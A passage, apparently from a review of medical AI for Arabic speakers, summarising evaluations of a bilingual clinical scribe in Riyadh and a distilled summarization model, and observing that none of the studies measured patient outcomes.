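Only one system in this section has a reported trial in a working clinic, and it takes notes rather than advising patients. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* describes software that listened to consultations in family medicine clinics in Riyadh and drafted the medical record. Independent evaluators scored the notes from 55 consultations, 40 of them mainly in Arabic. The average score was 42.4 out of 45 for Arabic and 37.8 out of 40 for English, or about 94% for both. In *Democratizing cost-effective,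 agentic artificial intelligence to multilingual medical summarization through knowledge distillation*, eight Arabic speakers compared a specialised model with Jais, but on only three synthetic consultations.

None of these evaluations measured whether patients were better off. The Ramadan study involved no patients, the scribe's evaluators rated notes, and the helpline researchers did not know what happened to callers afterwards. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the same Lebanese helpline that found callers were less distressed by the end of a call. Researchers could at least use the same measure of distress to compare calls with and without a model's help.
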